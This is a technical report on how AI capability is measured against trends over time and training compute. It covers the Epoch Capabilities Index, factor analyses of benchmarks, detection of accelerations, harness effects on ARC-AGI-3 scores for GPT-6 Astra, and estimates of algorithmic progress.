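A residual confined to one kind of task fits the specialisation that Ho and colleagues suspect, because a broad improvement would raise all the predicted scores too. But leakage of benchmark questions into training data can also affect just one kind of task. A developer that collects a lot of code for training is more likely to pick up questions from a coding benchmark than from an image benchmark.

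Epoch AI ran SWE-bench Verified itself with a consistent set-up, so differences in testing probably don't explain the gap on that benchmark. Ho and colleagues checked eight large developers and found that none had published a GeoBench score, which makes it less likely, though not impossible, that Google tuned its models for that test.

Ho and colleagues used the same check of published scores to look for benchmark tuning in general. They counted a benchmark as a target if at least one of the eight developers had reported a score on it. They then estimated every model's capability twice, once from 9 target benchmarks and once from 10 others, using only benchmarks created since 2024 so that the two groups would be about equally difficult. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the targets, or about two and a half months of progress at the frontier. Random divisions of the benchmarks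 often produced differences that large, with p-values from 0.10 to 0.37 depending on which benchmark fixed the scale.

This does not prove that tuning is rare. The test used only 19 benchmarks, and an average over all models can hide a large effect in one developer's models. Ho and colleagues also tried to exclude systems built for a single benchmark from their data. Epoch AI says there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, optimise for benchmarks more aggressively, which would make the index overrate those models.

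Epoch AI also publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity on the same scale as the general ECI. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics index of 160 does as well in mathematics as a typical model with a general ECI of 160. The five-point difference is like a residual averaged over a whole field. A problem with one benchmark affects it less than it would affect a single score, but Epoch AI will calculate such an index from as few as two benchmarks.

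### One dimension, three or four

If developers' models differ in a consistent way, a second number per model should capture some of the difference. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis to look for one. The first component had positive weights on every benchmark and captured about half the variance. The second had large positive weights on tasks that involve operating a computer or taking a long series of actions, and negative weights on video, visual physics and the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics questions. It was named "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models on it were all Claude models, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

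The second component was only about large enough to distinguish it from what random data of the same shape would produce. The analysis required a complete table, so Epoch AI filled in each model's missing scores using the five most similar models. This may make models look more alike than they are.

Epoch AI gives two possible explanations for the dominant first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on all kinds of tasks, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the skills are unrelated, and scores rise together only because developers work on all of them at once. The benchmark data would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI considers Claudiness slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's success with coding agents had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

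Two earlier studies borrowed their methods from research on human intelligence. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) reports that in one of them, Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three factors behind the results of 29 models on 34 tasks, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The fit was poor, which they attributed to the small sample. Comprehension correlated with each of the other two factors (0.43 and 0.51), so the three are not fully separate abilities.

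Ilić and Gignac (2024) examined 591 models and found a general factor that accounted for 66% of the variance. The factor structure they accepted also had a second factor, which combined reading and writing with specialist knowledge.

A 2026 extension of the ECI uses four skills: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long agent tasks, and older question-answering tests. It is Bayesian, so it starts from stated assumptions and produces a range of plausible values for each skill. It predicts left-out scores much better than a one-skill version. But its data include human test-takers, most of whom do very well on abstract puzzles and poorly on graduate-level science, while many models do the reverse. Including humans may therefore be part of why the index needs more than one skill.

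The data behind this index cover only 6% of the possible combinations, and repeated fits produced different sets of skills until its developers assumed that experts are at least as good as less expert people at every skill and that each new release in a model line probably improves on the last. The second assumption could be a problem for studying jumps, because it pulls the estimate for a sparsely tested new model towards the improvement people already expect.

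Zhang and colleagues found that three components explain about 95% of the variance in their data, but only the first rises clearly with pre-training compute. The other two may reflect real differences between models, but because neither has a clear compute trend, a high value on either does not show that a model is more capable than its compute would predict.

These studies contradict each other less than their different factor counts suggest. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, point out that the factors depend heavily on which systems and benchmarks are analyzed. A set of benchmarks with no image tests cannot reveal a separate skill with images. Researchers also use different criteria for keeping a factor, such as whether it improves predictions or stands out from random data.

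### How a residual can disappear

Suppose that scores on a coding benchmark, in logits, equal a model's general capability plus 0.8 times its coding skill. Model A has a general capability of 0.4 and a coding skill of 1.0. An index that uses only general capability predicts

σ(0.4) ≈ 60%,

but the model scores

σ(0.4 + 0.8 × 1.0) ≈ 77%.

The model scores 77%, which is 17 points above the one-number index's prediction. A fit with three dimensions (general capability, coding and vision) would predict the 77% exactly. The model's coding ability is the same under either fit, but the three-dimensional fit counts the 17 points as part of its skill profile instead of as a residual.

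Model B has the same general capability and a coding skill of 0. However, questions from all the coding benchmarks in the data leaked into its training, which adds 0.8 logits to each of its coding scores, so it also scores 77%. The three-dimensional fit gives it a coding skill of 1.0, the same as model A, and again finds no residual. The extra dimension explains A's real coding strength, but it also hides the anomaly in B's scores. A new, equally difficult coding benchmark written after both models finished training would tell them apart, because A should score about 77% and B about 60%.

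A principal component analysis with as many components as benchmarks reproduces every score exactly, so no model could be off-trend. One safeguard is to fix the components using earlier models, then estimate the new model's skills without the benchmark being checked. This keeps an odd score from influencing its own prediction, but it would not have revealed model B's inflated score, because its other coding scores were inflated too.

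### Separating ability from the test

Construct validity, a term from psychology, is the extent to which a test measures the ability that people take it to measure. Psychologists judge this partly from correlations. Scores on two mathematics tests should correlate with each other, and more strongly than either does with scores on a history test. If all tests correlated equally well with one another, there would be no evidence for a separate mathematical ability.

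Kearns, in a master's thesis at Oxford, combined the factor models that psychologists use with scaling laws. In a principal component analysis, anything that moves the scores can end up in the components, including the effects of confusing wording or an awkward answer format. A factor model gives each benchmark its own error term to absorb such effects, but the earlier factor studies took no account of model size. Kearns uses both ideas:

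F = w log n + ε

B′ = LF + E

Here n is a model's parameter count and F is its capabilities, which depend partly on size and partly on other properties (ε). B′ is the model's benchmark scores after a logit transformation that accounts for guessing. L contains the weight of each capability on each benchmark, and E is the error.

Kearns fitted this to the results of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, with five capabilities. When the fit used raw scores and no information about size, a single factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. In the full version, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36%. Kearns concludes that both the dominant factor and Ilić and Gignac's general factor were stand-ins for model size.

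The thesis's results only partly support this. With transformed scores but no information about size, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 37%, so the transformation had already broken up the dominant factor. Adding size improved two standard measures that weigh fit against complexity, but it made the fit slightly worse.

Kearns also removed the estimated effect of model size directly from the scores, and the average correlation between tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. Models of the same size still tend to be strong or weak across many tasks. Differences in compute may explain some of this, since parameter count doesn't measure how much text a model was trained on, but a general ability would also produce this pattern.

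To test whether these capabilities predict anything new, Kearns left out each of the 19 tasks in turn and estimated capabilities from the other 18. Kearns then fitted the left-out task on the lowest-scoring 80% of models and predicted the scores of the top 20%. The average squared error on the transformed scale was 1.16 with the new method, 1.47 with principal components and 3.56 with size alone.

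The new method did better than principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). That test treats the two sets of errors as unrelated. Pairing the published errors task by task gives a p-value of about 0.18, which is still weak evidence. About 70% of the advantage comes from a single task, on which both methods did badly.

Kearns did not test for leakage. The error term could account for a quirk of one task, but leaked questions from several related tasks could look like a capability, as they did for model B. All 19 tasks also come from one collection and use multiple-choice questions, so skill at that format could be mistaken for a more general ability.

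Zhou and colleagues measure abilities without extracting factors. They wrote 18 rubrics for rating, from 0 to 5 or more, how much a question demands of different abilities and kinds of knowledge, and had a language model apply them to 16,108 questions. They then estimated each model's ability on each scale from how it performed at different levels of demand. These estimates do not depend on which other models are in the sample. For example, a model with abilities of (1, 2, 4, 2) should fail a question with demands of (0, 4, 1, 0), because its second ability is 2 and the question demands 4.

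One of the scales rates how unusual a question is, because a model may have memorised a familiar one. If a model did much better on familiar questions than on unusual ones with otherwise similar demands, that would suggest memorisation, which a benchmark average cannot show. That gap would not prove leakage, though, because a question can look familiar without having been in the model's training data.

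## Jumps measured against the trend over time

A broad improvement leaves almost no residual on individual benchmarks, so researchers look for it by fitting models' estimated capability against release date and comparing each model with earlier ones.

### Fitting a line to the record-holders

The simplest fit is a straight line,

capability = a + b × release date + residual,

where b is the rate of progress. Researchers usually include only models that set a record when they came out, because most other releases are smaller or cheaper and would fall below the line.

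In September 2026, Epoch AI fitted a line to the ECI scores of 13 record-setting reasoning models, from OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The line rose by 14 points a year. A separate line through ten record-setting non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, rose by 6 points a year.

Ho and colleagues found a trend of 0.55 units a year, which covers both types of model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart on the paper's scale and 20 points apart on the ECI, so the trend is about 13 ECI points a year, with a 95% interval of about 11 to 16.

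Epoch AI also estimates where the next record-setting model should fall. It refits the line to 500 resampled versions of the index, to reflect uncertainty in the capability estimates, and adds the usual scatter of models around each line. This gives a range that should contain the next record-setter 90% of the time.

The gap between two consecutive records is a poor estimate of the rate of progress. GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro came out seven weeks apart in 2026 and differ by 3.2 points, a rate of about 24 points a year. Claude Fable 5 set the next record about seven weeks later with a gain of 0.8 points, or 6 points a year. These rates would suggest an acceleration in April and a slowdown in June, although GPT-5.5 Pro and Fable 5 are both close to the same trend line. Fable 5's 90% interval runs from 159.3 to 165.8, a range equal to more than five months of progress at the usual rate.

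### One high point or a new slope

Suppose a model scores five points above the trend line. If later models return to the line, the result was an isolated high point. If they stay about five points above it, there was a one-off gain, and progress then continued at its old pace. Progress has sped up only if the gap keeps widening.

A faster rate of improvement can take months to detect. If the rate doubled from 14 to 28 points a year, the best models would move above the old trend line by about 1.2 points a month. Starting from the line in September 2026, they would take nearly six months to leave Epoch AI's 90% range.

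Ho and colleagues tried to detect accelerations sooner. They simulated model capabilities that suddenly start to improve faster while benchmarks get harder at a steady rate. They then generated artificial benchmark scores, estimated capabilities from the scores alone, and fitted two joined straight lines to the estimates for the best models. They estimated the date of the bend as part of the fit. They counted an acceleration as detected if the second line was steeper than the first by more than a set ratio.

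With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the rate within two to three months when all models sped up. Noise had the largest effect on detection time, and the size of the acceleration made little difference. Raising noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long.

When Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress, the method also raised false alarms 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. If progress really sped up in 20 out of 100 periods and the method caught all 20, it would also raise about 30 false alarms in the other 80, so only about 40% of its alarms would be real. Ho and colleagues recommend using it to flag possible accelerations that need further investigation.

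On real data, they found a bend in April 2024, when the rate rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. This 1.95-fold increase fell just short of their threshold of two. Epoch AI later reported a similar result, with the best ECI score rising 90% faster from April 2024. It also reported a 40% acceleration from October 2024 in the time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

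A line with a bend always fits past data at least as well as a straight line, so Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the bend also improves predictions. It compared eight kinds of curve, including a straight line, a line with one bend, an exponential, and separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. It fitted each curve to the early data, measured the prediction errors over the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated this. It also left out observations to see whether the best curve changed. A result that depends on a single exceptional model should fail this check.

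Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizons and a combined mathematics index. Across these three, fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions, but several other accelerating curves also predicted well, so Epoch AI could not determine an exact growth rate. The fourth, based on the coding benchmark WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. The benchmark gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and recent training may not have targeted these conditions. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

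In Epoch AI's September fit, reasoning models brought both a one-off gain and a faster rate of progress. When o1-mini came out in September 2024, the trend line for reasoning models started 4.7 points above the line for non-reasoning models, almost nine months of progress at the older rate. By late February 2025, the gap had grown to 8.3 points. The evidence for a lasting change is fairly good in mathematics and programming, where computers can easily check answers and reward correct ones during training. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without such checks.

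### GPT-6 Astra on the index and on ARC-AGI-3

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra began rolling out on 3 September 2026, and Epoch AI gave it an ECI of 167. GPT-5 had scored 150 in August 2025, so the rise was 17 points in 13 months. The reasoning line, fitted before Astra came out, predicts 165.3 for Astra's rollout date, with a 90% range of 162.0 to 170.8. Astra was 1.7 points above the trend, or about six weeks ahead of it, and well within the range.

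Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 looks completely different. In this benchmark, AI systems have to work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive games. According to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, Claude Opus 4.6 was the best frontier model when the benchmark launched in March 2026, scoring 0.5%. Less than six months later, Astra scored 62.7%.

To see whether steady progress could produce this, treat the ARC-AGI-3 score as an ordinary accuracy for the moment. The change from 0.5% to 62.7% is 5.8 logits. Opus 4.6 has an ECI of 155.0, so the two models are 12 points apart, and the required slope is

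5.8 / 12 ≈ 0.48 logits per ECI point.

With this slope, steady three-point increases in ECI give the following scores. Each step takes about two and a half months at the trend rate.

| ECI | ARC-AGI-3 score on the curve |
|---|---|
| 155 | 0.5% |
| 158 | 2% |
| 161 | 8% |
| 164 | 28% |
| 167 | 63% |
| 170 | 88% |

The index rises by the same amount at each step, but the first step adds less than two percentage points to the ARC-AGI-3 score and the fourth adds 34. Anyone who watched only the score would see almost no change for months and then a sudden jump.

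ARC-AGI-3's slope of 0.48 logits per ECI point is steep compared with other benchmarks. Winogrande, which Ho and colleagues used to fix their scale, has a slope of only about 0.04. FrontierMath's hardest level is closer to ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports scores of about 75% for GPT-5.5 and 88% for Fable 5, which are 3.8 ECI points apart, giving a slope of 0.23. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5 instead, which scored below 10%, gives a slope of at least 0.33. Each of these slopes is very rough because it is based on two models, but they suggest that ARC-AGI-3 is about 1.5 to 2 times as steep as FrontierMath, which is unusual but not wildly out of line.

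Comparing these two models also exaggerates the pace of progress. Opus 4.6 was 2.2 ECI points below the trend for record-setting models when it came out, and Astra was 1.7 above it, so only about 8 of the 12 points between them are progress along the trend. The benchmark's curve is steep, so small differences in ECI produce large differences in score. A model exactly on the trend in September 2026, with an ECI of 165.3, would score about 42% on this curve. Astra's 1.7-point lead corresponds to about 20 percentage points on ARC-AGI-3.

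Claude Opus 5 provides a partial check on the curve. At its ECI of 161.6, the curve gives 11%, but ARC Prize reported a score of 30% in July 2026. The curve may have the wrong shape, or Opus 5 may be especially good at these games. However, the 90% interval for its ECI reaches 164.7, where the curve gives 36%, so uncertainty in the index could account for the whole difference.

The logistic curve may not suit ARC-AGI-3, because the score depends on both whether a system completes the games and how efficiently it does so compared with people. A model can raise its score by taking fewer actions on levels it could already finish, so 62.7% does not mean that Astra solved 62.7% of the games. The arithmetic shows that a near-trend model can plausibly make a leap of this size, but it doesn't rule out other contributing factors, such as training on similar games.

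### The same model under two test set-ups

ARC Prize published a second ARC-AGI-3 result of 99.9% for Astra on the same day. The difference came from the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the test. The 62.7% came from ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models. The 99.9% came from a harness that lets the model use OpenAI's own features for managing its context, the text and other information it can draw on at each step.

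The gap between the two harnesses is 6.4 logits, larger than the 5.8 between Opus 4.6 and Astra. On the rough curve above, that gap corresponds to 13 ECI points, or about 11 months of progress at the trend rate. This conversion is fragile because logits change quickly near 100%. If the higher score were 99% instead of 99.9%, the gap would be 4.1 logits. Even so, a chart that showed older models on the standard harness and Astra on the other harness would make the jump look much bigger, even though the model would be the same.

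Scores at the ceiling make improvements hard to measure on other benchmarks too. OpenAI calls Astra "a significant jump in cyber capabilities" and reports that it scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. A score of 100% has no finite logit, so the size of the improvement can't be calculated from this result. If ExploitBench were about as steep as FrontierMath's hardest level, the six-point ECI difference between the two models would be enough to raise the score from 78.5% to around 95%.

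### Claude Mythos Preview

It is harder to say whether Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was off trend. In spring 2026, METR estimated that its time horizon was "at least 16 hours", but METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the true value could be 17 hours or far more.

Whether Mythos Preview is above the trend also depends on which earlier Opus model the trend starts from. Gregory Lewis, in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026), gives METR's estimates as 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. Ho and colleagues cite evidence that horizons may have been doubling about every four months since 2024. At that rate, a trend starting from Opus 4.5 reaches about 10 hours by the end of March 2026, which would put Mythos Preview clearly above it. A trend starting from Opus 4.6 reaches about 16 hours by then, so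 the model could be exactly on trend.

The ECI does not settle the question either, because Epoch AI's September table has no entry for Mythos Preview. If Mythos Preview was already as capable in early April as Fable 5 was in June, with an ECI of 162.5, it would have been about three points above the trend but still below the upper limit of 163.8. Fable 5 was only half a point above the trend when it came out. So if Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend, the best public models did not keep moving further above it over the next two months, as they would have after a lasting acceleration.

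An acceleration test is especially prone to error when it places the bend just before the newest model. The new slope then depends almost entirely on that model's score, and the short time since the previous record magnifies any error. If two records are two months apart, an error of two ECI points in one of them changes the estimated rate by 12 points a year, almost as much as the trend itself.

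### Releases after September 2026

Epoch AI's trend line predicts an ECI of about 168 for 17 November 2026, the day OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, with a 90% range of roughly 165 to 174. Astra would need an ECI above about 174 to count as above trend by this standard.

According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), the model scored 5.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's results on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. That gain cannot be converted into ECI points without the benchmark's slope. The lower cost would not affect the ECI, since the index uses only scores.

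The apparent size of a capability jump can depend heavily on the benchmark, as results for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 show. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that the model scored 69.9% on the coding benchmark FrontierSWE v2, up from 56.3% for Fable 5.1. On RoboDojo, which tests control of a simulated two-armed robot, the score rose from 27.6% to 64.9%. These gains equal 0.6 logits on FrontierSWE v2 and 1.6 on RoboDojo. The RoboDojo gain might be larger because scores on that benchmark rise steeply with general capability, or because the model improved at robot control in particular, and two scores are not enough to tell which.

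### Whether equal steps on the scale mean equal progress

All these comparisons treat a point of ECI as the same amount of progress wherever it falls on the scale. Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. Measurements can show that one model is better than another, but the size of the difference depends on how the scale was built. A 15-point difference in IQ, for instance, doesn't necessarily mean the same difference in intelligence at 85 as at 130.

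For the ECI, the spacing comes from assuming that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, with only the position and steepness varying. Other shapes can fit about equally well. In a comparison Lewis cites, the usual curve and a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% had R² values of 0.86 and 0.87. He considers the choice of curve a fairly minor problem, because it would change small gaps between models more than the overall pattern.

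Lewis is more concerned that the benchmarks change along with the models. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mainly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. If these tests shift the index towards those skills, reasoning models will seem to improve faster. Lewis found that the slopes of benchmarks from 2024 onwards were on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones.

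METR's time horizons may have a similar problem. About a quarter of its tasks are short, single-step software actions, and most of the rest are much longer. Progress in the overall score sped up around when models had finished the short tasks. If the longer tasks distinguish more sharply between models, the score would speed up there even if models improved steadily. The accelerations in the ECI and in time horizons might then come from the same measurement problem, so they would not be independent evidence of faster progress.

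Lewis acknowledges that his evidence is far from conclusive. The newer benchmarks may have steeper curves, and the index may have accounted for this correctly.

Epoch AI holds that the ECI scale is linear in theory, so changes in its slope indicate faster or slower progress. That mostly restates the assumption Lewis disputes. A better reply to Lewis uses only the order of the models. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 came out in December 2024 with an ECI of 142.7. GPT-4.5, the best model without such reasoning, came out two months later and reached only 137.6. Stretching or squeezing the scale cannot reverse that order. No other model overtook o1 until Gemini 2.5 Pro at the end of March 2025, and this lead of three and a half months is measured in time, so it doesn't depend on the ECI scale being linear.

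This reply answers the objection about uneven spacing, but it only partly answers the one about a change in the mix of benchmarks, because that change could also alter the order. Refitting the index separately on older and newer benchmarks would test this more directly. Lewis did not try it because each fit would have so little data that noise might hide a real acceleration.

His objection matters most for claims that compare distant parts of the scale, such as the claim that progress since 2024 has been twice as fast as before. It matters less for Astra's place on the trend, because Astra is compared mainly with models from the preceding year, and even a distorted scale is usually close to linear over a short stretch.

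## Models that outperform their training compute

A trend over time shows how fast the best models are improving, but it doesn't account for their training compute. Ruan and colleagues plotted general capability (PC-1, their weighted sum of benchmark scores) against the logarithm of training compute. Most of their models follow one clear pattern, but Microsoft's Phi models are well above it.

The data include two Phi models, with 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. The table compares the smaller, Phi-1.5, with BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model trained with almost the same compute, and with Llama-2-7B, trained with 72 times as much.

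| | Phi-1.5 | BLOOM-560M | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (10²¹ FLOPs) | 1.17 | 1.15 | 84 |
| MMLU | 44% | 24% | 44% |
| ARC-Challenge | 53% | 25% | 53% |
| HumanEval | 34% | 1% | 13% |
| HellaSwag | 64% | 37% | 78% |
| XWinograd | 51% | 58% | 75% |

Phi-1.5 matches Llama-2-7B on the two exam-style tests, MMLU and ARC-Challenge, and easily beats it at programming. But it is 14 points behind on HellaSwag, and it does little better than guessing on XWinograd's multilingual puzzles, which have two options each. From the XWinograd scores alone, someone might have placed Phi-1.5 below the compute trend.

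Any single compute trend across many developers will have outliers like this. In an early study, *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), David Owen fitted such trends to public models from different families. According to Ho and colleagues, he found that compute predicts benchmark scores moderately well. Fitting one trend to all developers treats them as equally efficient, so differences in efficiency show up as residuals. Giving each family its own line, as Ruan and colleagues do, removes those residuals without explaining them. Phi has only two data points, so its line would fit perfectly whatever the cause.

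### Phi's synthetic training data

Ruan and colleagues think Phi probably stands out because their estimates omit some of the compute behind it. Phi's developers trained it on synthetic data (text generated by other models), and the formula 6ND does not count the compute used to generate that data.

Ruan and colleagues do not estimate this cost, but a rough calculation shows how large it could be. If a model with 175 billion parameters had written all 150 billion tokens that Phi-1.5 trained on, at two operations per parameter per token, it would have used

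2 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹¹) ≈ 5.3 × 10²² FLOPs,

or 45 times Phi-1.5's recorded compute. The total would then be almost two-thirds of Llama-2-7B's. If Phi-1.5 had instead read each synthetic token five times, generation would have cost only a fifth as much, and the total would be about a seventh of Llama-2-7B's. On a logarithmic scale, these two cases close about nine-tenths and about half of the gap in compute. The size of the generating model is invented, so the calculation shows only that the explanation is plausible.

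Ruan and colleagues also compared how much different model families gain from chain-of-thought prompting as their training compute grows. Phi starts to benefit at much lower compute than the other families, but its gains then grow more slowly. DeepSeek-Coder, a family trained specifically on code, shows a similar pattern. Ruan and colleagues conclude that pre-training data has an important influence on how models scale.

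For this comparison, "Observational Scaling Laws" reused the curves it had already fitted to all the families together and redrew them against each family's own compute, using the conversion behind family-equivalent FLOPs. If a family is capable at low compute but improves slowly as compute grows, the redrawn curve will tend to show early gains that level off. Phi's early gains therefore partly reflect the same result as its high position on the original plot. Phi's two models also differ in more than scale, since the larger one has twice the parameters but was trained on nine times as many tokens.

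Even so, training data is a plausible explanation, because both off-trend families were trained on unusual data. The comparison cannot show which property of the data matters. Phi's text may have been clearer than ordinary web pages, concentrated more on school subjects and code, looked more like exam questions, or passed on knowledge from the model that wrote it. Any of these could raise scores on MMLU and HumanEval while doing little for multilingual puzzles. Leaked test questions could have the same effect, which researchers can check more directly by testing models on newly written questions. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on datasets that differ in only one respect.

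### What 6ND leaves out

Besides synthetic data, 6ND usually omits the teacher model in distillation, reinforcement learning, and computation at answer time.

In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with only 3% of the training compute. A chart that counts only the small model's training shows an efficiency gain of more than 30 times. If the teacher's training is included, the total is 103% of BERT's compute and the gain disappears. The 3% figure is right for a developer who already has the teacher, but it does not show that anyone could have reached that capability from scratch with so little compute.

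Leaving reinforcement learning out of compute estimates used to make little difference. For instruction-tuned models, Ruan and colleagues counted only pre-training tokens because later training typically used a small fraction of the data. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) says that until recently, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. The reasoning methods that appeared around September 2024 changed this, and by one estimate developers could increase this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that started at 1% of pre-training compute would match it after eight months, and 6ND would then miss half the total.

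Training compute figures don't include the compute a model uses to answer questions, but using more of it can raise scores considerably. A model that writes 10,000 tokens before answering uses roughly 100 times as much compute on the question as it would if it wrote 100. On a chart of score against training compute, a higher score gained this way moves the model up but not to the right.

All four omissions understate a model's compute, so they bias residuals upwards rather than averaging out across many models as random errors would. The bias is strongest for developers who rely on these techniques.

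### The effect of a threefold error

Ho and colleagues estimate how quickly their one-number measure of capability rises with compute. Within a model family, capability increases by about 0.168 for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. Suppose a developer used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, but an analyst records 10²⁵. The prediction will be too low by

0.168 × ln 3 ≈ 0.18 units.

A model exactly on the trend will therefore seem to have a residual of +0.18. At the usual rate of 0.55 units a year, that equals four months of progress by the best models, or about 4.4 ECI points. The slopes of individual families range from 0.12 to 0.20, so the error would be between 0.13 and 0.22 units.

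An error of this size is quite possible, since the figures for Gemma-3-12B differ by even more. Many recent closed models have no published compute figure. Ruan and colleagues could not get training details for the proprietary models in their agent tests, and their table lists no compute even for Mistral-7B, whose parameters are public. Analysts can estimate the missing values from what a company reveals about its hardware or spending, but a modest positive residual may then reflect an error in the compute estimate.

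### GPT-5 and the old compute trend

Until 2025, OpenAI trained each new whole-numbered GPT model with roughly 100 times as much compute as the last. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOPs of pre-training to continue this pattern. But Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, although the exact amounts are uncertain.

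GPT-5 was nevertheless 0.56 units more capable on the scale that Ho and colleagues use. At their slope of 0.168, a gain of that size from compute alone would require

exp(0.56 / 0.168) ≈ 28 times as much compute.

If GPT-5 used half as much compute as GPT-4.5, the old trend would put it 0.12 units below GPT-4.5, but it was actually 0.56 above. Its residual relative to GPT-4.5 would therefore be 0.68 units, equivalent to more than a year of progress.

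Epoch AI attributes this to OpenAI's focus on post-training a model smaller than GPT-4.5. In its example, an older recipe spends $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. With newer reasoning methods, the same $2 million of post-training gives equal performance with only $20 million of pre-training. Epoch AI warns that this tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data and varies by benchmark. It thinks OpenAI did not apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 because that would have taken too much time and experimental compute while competitors were catching up.

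The old trend also underpredicts the capability of other recent models. According to Epoch AI, most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. OpenAI's o3 was one of them, and its capability was 0.91 units higher than GPT-4's. On the old trend, a threefold increase in compute accounts for only 0.18 units, about a fifth of that gain.

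GPT-5's compute also depends on what is counted. Epoch AI points out that a larger model may generate training data for a smaller one, and that it isn't clear whether the larger model's training should then count. Epoch AI's figures also cover only the final training run. OpenAI probably used more total compute, including experiments, to develop GPT-5 than to develop GPT-4.5.

### When the whole field moves above the line

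Researchers look for something unusual about a model if it alone is above the compute trend, but if nearly all new models are above the trend, they usually conclude that developers have learned to get more out of the same compute. They call this algorithmic progress and measure it by how much the compute needed to reach a given capability falls each year.

Ho and colleagues use the formula

capability = k ln(compute) + b,

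where k is the slope and b is a model's efficiency. With k fixed, b is simply the model's residual plus a constant, so their measure of algorithmic progress is the rate at which the residuals of the best models rise. They took k from three families (LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1), so that differences in recipe would not distort it. Among record-setting models, b rose by 0.297 units a year. Converted into compute, this is

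exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6,

so a given capability required about six times less compute each year.

This gives a better standard for judging a new model. A model released a year after the models used to fit a compute trend should be about 0.3 units (7 ECI points) above the trend line from general progress in the field alone. If it is 0.35 units above, only the remaining 0.05 may reflect something special about that model.

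The sixfold figure is very sensitive to the slope, k, which is in the denominator of an exponent. The estimate falls to about fourfold a year with LLaMA 2's slope of 0.20 and rises to about 20-fold with LLaMA 3.1's slope of 0.12. Across the three families and their confidence intervals, it ranges from 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result, but they found no strong reason to exclude it.

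Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main estimate because a teacher's compute would distort the relationship. But companies often do not reveal whether a model is distilled, and they think even o3 may have learned partly from GPT-4.5. Including the known distilled models changed the estimate only slightly, to about 5× per year.

### Why the published rates differ

An earlier paper, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), put the rate at about 3 times a year. It measured capability by next-token loss and used a scaling law in which the loss depends on parameters and training tokens. It treated better methods as equivalent to a larger network or more data, so the effective number of parameters and tokens could grow with the calendar year. The formula assumes that efficiency depends only on the date, so all developers have equally good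 methods at any given time. Epoch AI reports that the researcher Parker Whitfill has argued this kind of assumption could seriously bias the result, perhaps making the estimated growth rate as much as nine times too fast.

Aaron Scher obtained a much higher figure, 16× to 60× a year, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by MIRI, a research institute concerned with risks from advanced AI. He tracked over time the least training compute used by any model to reach a given score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and repeated this for a series of scores.

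| Estimate | Compute reduction per year | What it holds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | About 3 times | Loss in next-token prediction, for models from 2012 to 2023, counting pre-training only |
| Ho and colleagues | About 6 times (range 1 to 50) | The slope of capability against log compute, for recent models not known to be distilled |
| MIRI | 16 to 60 times | A benchmark score that some model has already reached, for models from 2023 to 2025, including gains from post-training |

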